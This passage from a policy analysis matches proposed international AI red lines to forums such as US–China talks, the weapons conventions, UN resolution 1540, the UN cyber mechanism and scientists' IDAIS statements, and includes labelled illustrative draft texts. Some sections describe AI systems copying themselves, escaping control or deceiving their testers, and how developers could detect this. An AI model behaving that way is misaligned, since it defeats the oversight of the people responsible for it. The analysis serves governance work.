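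Xiao suggests a compromise on cyberattacks in which the two governments could agree on protected categories of critical infrastructure and on voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled operations. This is close to a limit on use and specific enough for outsiders to recognise many violations, although a government can deny responsibility for a cyberattack. Cyberattacks are also one of the most sensitive subjects, because each country suspects the other of preparing them.

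### Is a two-country deal worth pursuing?

The main argument for bilateral talks is that both leaders are willing to discuss AI. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and discussed it each time, even though Trump rejects global regulation of AI. The talks can also produce agreements quickly. The two sides agreed on an incident channel about four months after agreeing on a dialogue.

That speed depends on political will, which can disappear. Official dialogue had lapsed for more than two years before the current talks. Governments also agree to statements more readily than they change their conduct. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel, according to VOA, that September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. So far neither country has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

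Secrecy makes even the talks' modest results hard to use, because campaigners can't hold a government to a rule they have never seen and other countries can't copy it. Negotiators can reasonably reply that nobody would report a dangerous accident to a rival if the report might become public, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting sensitive information. That is a good argument for keeping incident reports confidential but a much weaker one for hiding the rule itself, so a sponsor could ask for a published rule and private reports.

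The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post whose holder helped to lead it survived the last change of president. At the start, probably only the two presidents can make their divided agencies cooperate, but a lasting understanding needs officials in both capitals who are responsible for carrying it out. Providing those officials is the main strength of the permanent body that Godek and Elmgren propose.

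Disputes over trade and chips constantly complicate the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce expires in January, and because the same officials handle AI and trade, a quarrel over tariffs could easily delay a meeting on safety. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

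MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the safety talks, and they note that McGuire, who favours tighter controls, agrees. Negotiators kept the two apart in New York, and the November restrictions did not stop the leaders from discussing military AI. But the separation also rules out a possible bargain, since China has little reason to accept burdensome limits on its developers in exchange for shared testing methods, and chips are what it has raised most often. American officials, by contrast, fear conceding too much. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warned in the Los Angeles Times against naive expectations, and the newspaper described a pattern in which China pleads that it is behind and wins concessions. A sponsor should keep trade out of talks on a rule that demands little of either side, such as human control over a defined military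 decision, though some linkage may be unavoidable for a more demanding limit on frontier models.

No other country takes part in the talks. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, but the channel as announced would not require the United States or China to warn Australia about a similar incident. The two powers can reply that a channel with many members would leak, and that a rule they both keep would protect other countries too. China also calls the dialogue a pathway to global governance. MacCarthy and Schonander think the exchange could later grow into a wider network of specialised regulators, as long as it has no regulatory powers.

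Other governments don't have to wait for that. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. The other G20 members could ask them to publish the Shenzhen understanding as a single sentence that specifies which military decisions it covers.

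## Which red lines suit which forum

Two presidents can settle between themselves how their armed forces use AI. They can do much less about a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank clerk, because such fraud can come from any country. The choice of forum therefore depends on what a red line prohibits, and five questions help to narrow it down:

1. Whose conduct must change?
2. How few states cover it?
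3. Can anyone detect a breach?
4. Does an existing treaty already reach it?
5. Which forum has accepted similar wording?

A government can order its soldiers and police to comply, so a ban on what they do needs a forum that national leaders take seriously. Companies comply when the law requires it, or sometimes when they have made a public promise that others can check, so a ban on what they build needs governments that will legislate or a meeting that the companies attend. Criminals ignore promises, so a ban aimed at them works only if nearly every state prosecutes them.

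If the conduct a red line would ban takes place in only a few states, that favours direct talks or a small group, even if many other states support the ban. For limits on AI systems, the number of states where the conduct takes place can rise quickly, because a capability that only the largest models have this year may appear in a free, downloadable model next year.

The choice of forum depends partly on how easily outsiders can detect a breach. Journalists and courts can uncover a social scoring scheme, but no outsider can see the software in a missile command centre. Where breaches are hard to detect and tempting to commit, the forum must be able to set up tests or inspections. A declaration may be enough for a rule that governments would keep anyway.

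Using an existing treaty can save years, because its members can agree that an old duty covers AI without ratifying anything. But they also inherit its gaps in membership, voting rule and old disputes.

Governments can differ in which existing agreements they have supported. When UNESCO's members adopted their recommendation against AI social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, China was a member and the United States was not. A sponsor can therefore quote that text with more effect to China than to the United States.

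If the answers point to different forums, the choice should usually depend on whose conduct must change, because familiar wording is of little use when those governments or companies are absent.

### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to Fakti's *The New Danger*. Israel, Egypt and Syria are among the states outside it. Members must give up biological weapons and prevent anyone on their territory from developing them. The convention does not mention AI, but a government that let a company sell detailed help with a pathogen could hardly claim to be meeting its duty of prevention.

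The members could therefore agree at a review conference that their duty to prevent covers AI models. They filled a similar gap in 1996, when they declared that the convention's main ban forbids the use of biological weapons, even though it does not mention use.

Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, and the convention has no inspectors. Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, and a working group has been trying to strengthen the convention since 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not found in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the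 words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, some of it only informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conferences are due in 2027 and 2032, so a sponsor who misses the first may wait five years for another.

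Some delegates are privately starting to wonder about using the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. It bans only the use of biological and chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that helps someone develop one.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is easier to work with. It has 193 members and an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The members look for consensus first, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide. In 2018, over Russia's objections, they used such a vote to let the inspectorate name those responsible for chemical attacks. Since then, divided votes have become fairly common.

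In a March 2026 report, the OPCW began listing ways people could misuse AI to make chemical weapons, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. A sponsor could ask OPCW members to adopt a decision that their duty to prevent such weapons covers AI. Amending the Chemical Weapons Convention would be much harder, since a single negative vote defeats an amendment.

### Security Council resolution 1540

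In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan called Security Council Resolution 1540 the only universal and legally binding instrument for keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. Its controls extend to related technology on national control lists. A government that added a dangerous AI model's weights to its list could argue that the resolution already required it to guard them. The UAE Mission to the UN has told the Security Council that non-state actors could misuse AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that governments and companies should develop safeguards together.

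Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a change to Resolution 1540. The 1540 Committee, which helps states carry out the resolution, has the same fifteen members as the Council but approves its experts' proposals only if no member objects. An elected member can therefore block guidance on AI in the committee, even though it cannot veto a new resolution.

The 1540 Committee is understaffed and divided. In mid-March 2026 it had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia insists they work under the committee's strict direction. Delegates had already asked for an end to the "political deadlock" in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

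Governments still take the resolution seriously. By March, 185 had reported on the laws they had passed to comply with it, and 157 had named a contact point. The committee has to finish a comprehensive review by December 2027. A sponsor could use the review to have AI formally recorded as a proliferation risk, even if the Council is not ready to adopt new duties.

### The UN's permanent mechanism on cyber security

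In 2025 the General Assembly replaced its temporary groups on cyber security with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all member states. The mechanism takes every decision by consensus, under rules that the United Nations published in 2024, and works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference. It may develop voluntary norms and consider whether states need new binding obligations.

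One of the voluntary norms that states have already accepted is that they should seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious digital tools and techniques. This norm could almost serve as a red line. An AI agent built to break into power stations would plainly be such a tool.

Delegates at the first full meeting of the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security, in July 2026, described AI as a "force multiplier" that speeds up attacks and makes them easier for less skilled groups. But they also heard requests not to duplicate UN talks on AI governance, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute. The digital rights group Access Now urged the mechanism to address AI-related security risks, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

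An older dispute is over whether new cyber rules should be legally binding. Kommersant reports that Russia and several other states want binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary ones. The most a sponsor can reasonably hope for in this cycle is therefore a new voluntary norm on AI agents.

Campaigners may find it hard to get into UN talks. A single government can keep an organisation out without giving a reason. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) count 50 of 92 applicants blocked in the first year. Russia objected to 43 of them. Both writers' organisations were among those blocked, but the objections are on record. Kommersant reports that European states also turned away some Russian groups.

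Blocked organisations can still send written comments, which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, posts online. They probably have a better chance to be heard at the working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt. It meets from 7 to 11 December, and governments can nominate outside experts to speak there.

### The Human Rights Council

The General Assembly elects the Human Rights Council's 47 members for three-year terms. They decide by simple majority, no member has a veto, and their resolutions are recommendations. The Council also appoints independent experts to investigate particular subjects, and it reviews every UN member's human rights record in turn. Both procedures can expose a surveillance programme that a government would rather keep secret.

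In February 2025 Trump ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council. China's second consecutive term finishes at the end of 2026, and the rules don't allow a third in a row. From January 2027 neither of the leading AI powers will have a vote. Their absence will make a resolution on AI surveillance easier to pass, but also easier for both governments to ignore.

Campaigners would like to use human rights law as the basis for red lines in general. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) describes a July meeting in Geneva where participants argued that this law already requires red lines and that governments should act on documented harm without waiting for scientific consensus. They also said that a use might be acceptable until it becomes widespread. This is sensible but hard to put into a treaty, because drafters would have to specify, for example, how many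 facial recognition cameras amount to mass surveillance.

### Results for the main proposals

| Red line | First forum | Reserve forum | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | US–China talks, then the five recognised nuclear powers | General Assembly, with a narrow text | Russia has not accepted the wording |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | General Assembly | Consensus rule; opposition from large arms producers |
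| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Security Council, building on resolution 1540 | The two weapons conventions | Vetoes; no shared test of what counts as help |
| Autonomous cyberattack | UN cyber mechanism | US–China talks | Dispute over binding rules; attackers can deny responsibility |
| Self-replication or escape from control | Geneva AI summit, June 2027 | US–China talks | Mostly only developers can see a breach |
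| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Human Rights Council | Council of Europe protocol | Governments would have to restrain their own agencies |
| Child sexual abuse material | Global Dialogue, May 2027 | General Assembly's Third Committee | Existing texts place few duties on developers |
| Impersonation of humans | ITU, the UN's digital agency | Global Dialogue | Fraudsters ignore standards |
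| Development of superintelligence | US–China talks | Supporters of the Finnish–Norwegian appeal | No agreed definition; neither power has offered to stop |

For autonomous weapons, a deal among a few states would cover too little. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build such weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Their use is also hard to detect. Many drones in the war in Ukraine steer themselves only for the last 500 metres, so the wreckage may not show whether a person or a program chose the target. The weapons convention is the forum to try first because the large producers belong to it and it has work planned until 2028. But nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, which is enough to start a treaty elsewhere.

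A ban on AI help with biological or chemical weapons would apply to developers, whose models non-state groups might misuse. Developers are also the most likely to notice such misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked many attempts to use its AI for potential biological weapons research, though according to Fakti the company warned that such research can also serve medicine. Existing law already prohibits much of what this red line would cover. Any of 189 governments can block a decision under the Biological Weapons Convention, while only five can veto one in the Security Council, and a Council decision binds all UN members at once. This makes the Council worth trying first, despite the poor state of international relations. If that fails, a sponsor could still take the chemical weapons part of the ban to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The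 Hague, where no single state can block a decision.

The victim of a cyberattack usually notices it eventually, but may never learn who was behind it or whether a human was directing it. A ban on releasing dangerous agents is therefore easier to check than a ban on using them, because the developer is known. The UN mechanism has the closest wording, which both the United States and China accepted. The bilateral talks are a good fallback, since Xiao's suggested list of protected infrastructure would be useful with only two signatures.

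Governments carry out most mass surveillance, and nearly every region has it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely ratified treaty, already forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The United States is a party, but China signed in 1998 and has never ratified it. China joined in adopting the UNESCO recommendation on AI, but the United States was outside UNESCO when it was adopted, so a sponsor needs both texts. The Human Rights Council could explain how the covenant's privacy rule applies to AI. A Council of Europe protocol would bind fewer states more firmly, though its present AI convention lets governments exempt national security.

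Child sexual abuse material and impersonation need different forums, though campaigners often mention them together. A 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to criminalise sexual images of children. Its definition covers representation "by whatever means", including simulated acts, and both the United States and China are parties. Hardly any government would defend such material, so the remaining tasks are to confirm that the protocol covers AI-generated images and to add a duty for developers. The G7 leaders' wording from June would be a good start.

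The law on AI systems that pass themselves off as people is less developed, although the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users when they are talking to a machine. A technical standard could help more than a declaration. In July the ITU announced a group to keep AI agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). ITU standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law. Even so, they would make honest companies' agents recognisable, so an agent without identification would look suspicious.

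Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly everything, is the hardest case. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Very few companies could breach such a ban soon, and almost all of them are in two countries. Large training runs also need enormous amounts of power and many chips, which inspectors can look for. But nobody has defined the point at which a system becomes superintelligent, and Trump speaks of "super intelligence" as something to protect from regulation. For now, the countries behind the Finnish–Norwegian appeal can do more useful work on capability thresholds than on the ban itself.

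### Nuclear launch in full

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and only their armed forces could let a machine decide whether to launch one. Russia and the United States own more than four fifths of the warheads. Russia has the most, so an agreement between the United States and China would leave out the largest arsenal.

No government is likely to let outsiders inspect the software in its nuclear command centre. Many red lines would fail without inspection, but a rule keeping launch decisions with humans depends on it less, because leaders have a strong reason of their own to keep that decision, and an automated response to a false alarm could destroy their own country. Some governments may still be tempted to automate part of the process. Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a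 bunker still had to take the last step. A sponsor should expect Russia to ask whether the new rule would permit such a system.

No treaty forbids letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, so there is no working inspection regime that could be extended to cover this.

Governments have already accepted wording that could serve as a red line on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2024 Biden and Xi accepted human control of the decision itself. Four of the five nuclear powers that the non-proliferation treaty recognises have therefore accepted the basic idea. The 2024 version is the safer starting point because the 2022 text is broader, since "informing"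 could cover the analysis of radar data.

The bilateral talks come first because the two governments only need to repeat their 2024 statement. Trump has not endorsed it, so renewing it in the action plan the two sides are preparing would show that it has survived a change of president. The next forum would be the five recognised nuclear powers, which have met as a group since 2009. The purpose of going there is to add Russia, and all five must agree to any statement the group issues.

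Russia may well refuse, since it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on nuclear command in 2025. If it does, a sponsor could return to the Assembly with one sentence on the decision to launch. India and Pakistan, which are not among the five, could then support it too.

A political declaration would be enough in any of these forums. A treaty would take years to ratify and, without inspectors, would reveal no more about compliance than a declaration. Asking each government to publish the domestic rule that keeps humans in charge would be more useful than seeking a treaty. The US Congress included such a rule in its defence act for 2025, as a statement of policy.

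### Self-replication in full

A ban on AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control is much harder to match to a forum. It must change the conduct of private developers, who decide what a model may access and how carefully to monitor it. The United States and China could regulate most of the leading developers, but not everyone who downloads an open model and gives it tools. That group will matter more as small models improve.

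A breach can be detected at three points. Before release, testers can give a model a computer and see whether it obtains its own weights, rents a server and starts a copy. While the company is using the model internally, activity logs may show an attempt. After an escape, a cloud provider might notice a customer it cannot identify running a large model. The developer controls the first two kinds of evidence and decides what to publish. The third comes late, and a copy on privately owned machines might never be detected.

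No treaty covers this conduct, but several non-binding texts mention it, including the Seoul ministers' statement and the G7's code of conduct. The United States accepted both under Biden, but China accepted neither.

The word "capable" creates a drafting problem in the Global Call's example, which would prohibit systems capable of replicating without explicit human authorisation. Any agent that can reach its own weights and a second computer can easily copy them, so a literal reading of the ban might cover many ordinary agents, depending on what access their developers have given them. Banning only the act of replication avoids this problem, but such a ban applies only once an unauthorised copy exists.

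One way round the problem is to prohibit developers from running a system that can reach both its own weights and outside computers, unless a named person has authorised it to make copies. An inspector could check compliance in the company's settings and records. The rule would cover internal use as well as released products, which matters because a developer usually runs its most capable model internally first. A skilled system might break through the access restrictions, so the rule would also have to require the developer to stop running any model that defeats them in a test.

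The Geneva AI summit suits this proposal best. Companies can sign up there directly, the American and Chinese governments have both attended earlier summits, and the Seoul wording comes from the same series of summits. A sponsor could ask developers to adopt the access rule and publish their test results by a fixed date, and ask governments to say when they will make both compulsory. The network of national institutes could design the test. The ITU's group on agents, in which China already takes part, could also settle definitions.

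The US–China talks are the fallback, even though they include the two governments that matter most. No companies take part, trade officials lead the negotiations, and neither side has published any wording on self-replication. Even without a ban, the two governments could usefully make unauthorised self-replication a reason for a warning through their incident channel.

Whichever forum adopts the rule, national law will have to make it binding on companies. A summit pledge does not bind a company that never signed it, and an understanding between two presidents does not bind any company until a legislature or regulator acts.

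### One package or separate lines

Matching each red line to its own forum means giving up, at least for now, the single treaty that the Global Call proposes. A single treaty has advantages because one body could check several bans, one set of definitions would apply to all of them, and governments could trade concessions. For example, a country that cares mostly about children's safety might accept limits on frontier models in return for progress on its own concern.

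Package deals sometimes succeed. In July 2025 a UN working group adopted by consensus the report that set up the permanent cyber mechanism. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, called the text a "finely balanced package" and asked delegates for only surgical changes, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Poorer countries got more attention to training and technical help, and Russia got a permanent forum it had long wanted. Everyone probably had something to lose by reopening the text, though it did not require any government to give up a weapon or a product.

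The biological weapons talks have been less successful. Delegates there are negotiating two new mechanisms together, one to review scientific developments and another to help countries with peaceful biology, and have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. No state has to stand by any agreed passage if the whole report fails. The scientific mechanism could assess what AI adds to the threat. At the end of August, after more than fifty working days of talks, most of its text was ready, but it had still not been created.

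An AI package would also face the opponents of every red line in it. The United States objects to binding rules on autonomous weapons, governments with large surveillance systems would object to limits on them, and companies would lobby against rules on frontier models. Under a consensus rule, the combined text would have to overcome all of this opposition. In practice, only the General Assembly could consider the whole package. The Global Dialogue, for example, excludes military AI, and the Human Rights Council has little expertise in guarding model weights.

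An intermediate design would follow the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which consists of a short general treaty and separate protocols on particular weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols. An AI convention could likewise set out the definitions and establish the oversight body in the main treaty, with one protocol for each ban. Governments would be tempted to pick the two easiest protocols, so the founders would have to make at least one protocol on dangerous systems compulsory, which would probably keep some governments from joining.

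Negotiating each red line separately is the better choice for the next few years. The statement on nuclear launch needs one more recognised nuclear power to join, and it should not have to wait until engineers agree on a test for self-replication. If states adopt two or three bans separately, a later convention can combine them, and its sponsors will know which states have complied.

Pursuing red lines in several forums mainly requires more people. In the same week of December 2026, the biological weapons group meets in Geneva and the cyber mechanism's working groups meet in New York. A small foreign ministry, or a campaign with a single arms control specialist, has to choose between them. Definitions can also diverge when different delegates write them. Sponsors can reduce this problem by sharing one list of definitions and adding a sentence to each text saying that it does not weaken any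 stricter rule adopted elsewhere.

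## Taking red lines from scientists' meetings into negotiations

A sponsor state needs a draft as well as a forum. Scientists have done much of the early drafting of limits on AI systems. Since 2023, researchers from China, North America and Europe have met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in March 2024 they published five red lines. Diplomats call such meetings track 2 talks because the participants are not officials, while track 1.5 talks mix officials with non-officials. Neither kind of talks can bind a government, so someone has to turn the scientists' red lines into a text that states will accept, and this changes the wording a good deal.

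### Five meetings and their statements

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, started the series. Their first statement, which CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces, asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI. The second meeting, in Beijing, produced a list of prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any system that:

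- can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- acts to "unduly increase its power and influence"
- gives anyone substantial extra help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

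The last red line, on deception, protects the others because testing a system is of little use if it can deceive the testers. The statement also called on governments to register large models and training runs, and to allow AI products onto world markets only if they came from countries whose rules had passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

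| Meeting | Main subject | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | An international coordination process |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Limits on development | Five red lines, registration, audited national rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergencies and proof of safety | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, research on verification |
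| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Verifiable global red lines and a body to coordinate standards |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological misuse | Capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release |

Scientists at the Venice meeting tried to make the Beijing red lines usable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The thresholds give regulators something to act on before a breach, which the Beijing text did not.

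In their Shanghai statement, the scientists said that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so this is a participant's interpretation, but the quoted sentence supports it.

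The London statement takes a different approach. Its full English text, given in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), never uses the term "red line". The statement predicts that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and it assigns a particular responsibility to the United States and China. It proposes that governments and developers set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". It mentions loss of control only near the end, as a later risk, and does not mention self-replication.

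Misuse by criminals and terrorists is an easier subject for two rival governments, since neither has to admit that its own companies might lose control of a model. Another US–China track 2 group had made a similar choice two months earlier, in NTI's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). In May, Bessent also spoke of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors", though no public document shows that he took the idea from either statement. Anyone who wants a ban on self-replication will have to use the earlier Beijing text.

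Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed at least three. The signatories at the first four meetings, listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, also include people close to government and industry. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's technology regulator signed in Venice, and two staff members of CAICT, a state-affiliated Chinese institute that tests AI and helps write standards, signed in Shanghai. Their signatures did not commit their employers. For example, Zhipu later missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

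### The steps from a statement to a government's text

The first step is to brief officials. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and it doesn't name the officials or any action they took. In July 2025 Hinton, Yao and others met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and spoke of a robust governance framework. Concordia AI points out that the official summaries of Hinton's meetings don't specify which risks he raised.

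The specific prohibition is usually lost first and replaced by "balance safety and development". A scientist can reduce this loss by leaving behind a page with one proposed sentence and asking which department would be responsible for it. On the American side, the organisers' accounts of the first four meetings describe no comparable session with officials.

The next task is to find a sponsor state. No government will want all five Beijing lines equally, so a sponsor will probably choose one and drop the rest. It may also drop supporting measures that hurt its own interests, such as the audit requirement for market access. Singapore would be a sensible choice to approach about self-replication. It belongs to the network of AI institutes, backed the Finnish–Norwegian appeal, and had someone from its regulator at the Venice meeting.

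A friendly ministry will often want to test the idea before attaching its name to it. Diplomats do this with a non-paper, an informal document that has no letterhead or signature and that its author can disown. It should fit on two pages and contain the proposed wording, the main definition and a way to check compliance. It leaves out the scientists' names and most of their evidence, but other delegations say more frankly what they could accept because nobody has asked them for a formal position.

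Definitions and thresholds take longer. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), on an expert meeting in Athens, lists seven areas for red lines but says the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. Shanghai AI Laboratory, several of whose researchers signed the Shanghai statement, has already written a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, cyberattacks and other dangers. A companion report evaluated 18 models against them. A drafter could ask a Western institute to check the self-replication results by repeating the tests.

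Red lines that nobody can measure tend to be dropped in negotiations. Of the Beijing lines, the one on power seeking is the most likely to go, since a delegate would ask what makes an increase in influence "undue". It also matters who writes the definitions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

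The sponsoring government submits a working paper or a draft resolution under its own name, and the forum's secretariat circulates it to every delegation. From then on the text belongs to that government. Its lawyers will have checked it against national law, and its diplomats may trade parts of it away. Governments often move numerical thresholds into an annex or drop them, because they don't want to set a figure that a new model might exceed before the vote.

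Delegates prefer agreed language because it saves them from arguing over new sentences, but it tends to make the text more general. For example, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai says that AI should always remain "under human control". Almost any government can support that, and a developer could claim to comply without changing anything. The sponsor of a red line therefore needs to decide in advance to defend the words that prohibit, the words that describe the prohibited act, and the words that specify which person or company has to comply.

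### One red line drafted for two forums

The Beijing line on replication shows how much has to change. The first version below is for a General Assembly resolution.

> **Illustration, not an adopted text:** *Calls upon* all States to take measures under their national law so that no developer within their jurisdiction runs a civilian artificial intelligence system in conditions that let it start a working copy of itself on another computer without explicit human approval, and so that developers promptly stop any system that has done so;

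| Beijing wording | Resolution | Reason and cost |
|---|---|---|
| "No AI system should" | "Calls upon all States to take measures under their national law" | The Assembly addresses governments, and national law reaches developers. The ban becomes a recommendation. |
| "be able to" | "runs … in conditions that let it" | Many ordinary agents could copy themselves if they had the access. Developers may still build systems with the skill. |
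| "copy" | "start a working copy of itself on another computer" | A back-up file does no harm until someone runs it. The wording no longer covers a system that builds a different one of similar ability, which the Beijing text includes. |
| "or improve" | Deleted | Developers use AI in their own research, so this needs a separate definition. Self-improvement is left out. |
| "approval and assistance" | "approval" | Cloud software starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, with no person helping each time. A standing approval could become too broad. |
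| No equivalent | "civilian" | This avoids the dispute over military AI. Armed forces' systems escape the rule. |
| No equivalent | "promptly stop" | The developer has a duty after a breach as well as before it. The paragraph sets no deadline. |

"Explicit human approval" survives because the Seoul ministers used almost the same condition in 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. They may not have copied it, since people who test models already used the term "autonomous replication". A Concordia AI transcript shows that its chief executive called for international red lines at the Seoul summit, but not that this influenced the ministers. Later users have also shortened the line. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, referred to "unauthorized self-replication" and did not include self-improvement in its examples.

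A bilateral text can be narrower and can call for one government to warn the other, which the Assembly could not easily arrange.

> **This is an illustration, not an adopted text.** To avoid loss of control, the two sides affirm the need to maintain human control over the copying of advanced AI systems. Each side will take steps to prevent developers under its jurisdiction from letting such a system copy itself, without explicit human approval, to computers they do not own or rent. If either side learns of such a copy that could reach computers in the other's territory, it will promptly inform the other through the AI incident channel.

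The opening words come from Xi, who spoke in July 2026 of measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). American negotiators may dislike these words but can delete them without damaging the rest. The phrase about the need to maintain human control repeats the 2024 nuclear statement. Using "advanced AI systems" avoids the dispute over the term "super intelligence".

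Treaty lawyers usually write "parties" and "shall" when they intend a legal duty, so "sides" and "will" indicate a political commitment. "Each side" makes the restraint mutual and leaves each government to regulate its own companies, which partly answers Cai's concern. The clause covers only copies that leave the developer's computers, because neither government is likely to tell the other what happens inside its leading laboratories. This is the draft's largest concession, because it would permit unapproved copies inside the laboratories that run the newest models.

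### Pugwash and the 1963 test ban

Supporters of the scientists' route often point to Pugwash. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, and in July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Venice meeting with the beginning of Pugwash. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped host the Venice meeting.

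In 1962, governments were trying to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which could look like earthquakes on seismic instruments. That September, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. In December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three such stations on Soviet territory.

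The sequence is good evidence that a proposal discussed by scientists reached the negotiations within three months, but weaker evidence that the scientists persuaded anyone. Soviet scientists travelled with their government's permission, and Moscow may have used them to see how Americans would react to an idea it was already considering.

The black-box proposal did not lead to a comprehensive test ban either. By early 1963 the Soviet Union would allow at most three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. It left underground testing legal and did not provide for black boxes. Public alarm about radioactive fallout and the Cuban missile crisis had also pushed the leaders towards a deal. Pugwash can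 reasonably claim that it kept scientists talking and supplied a serious proposal, but not that it produced the treaty.

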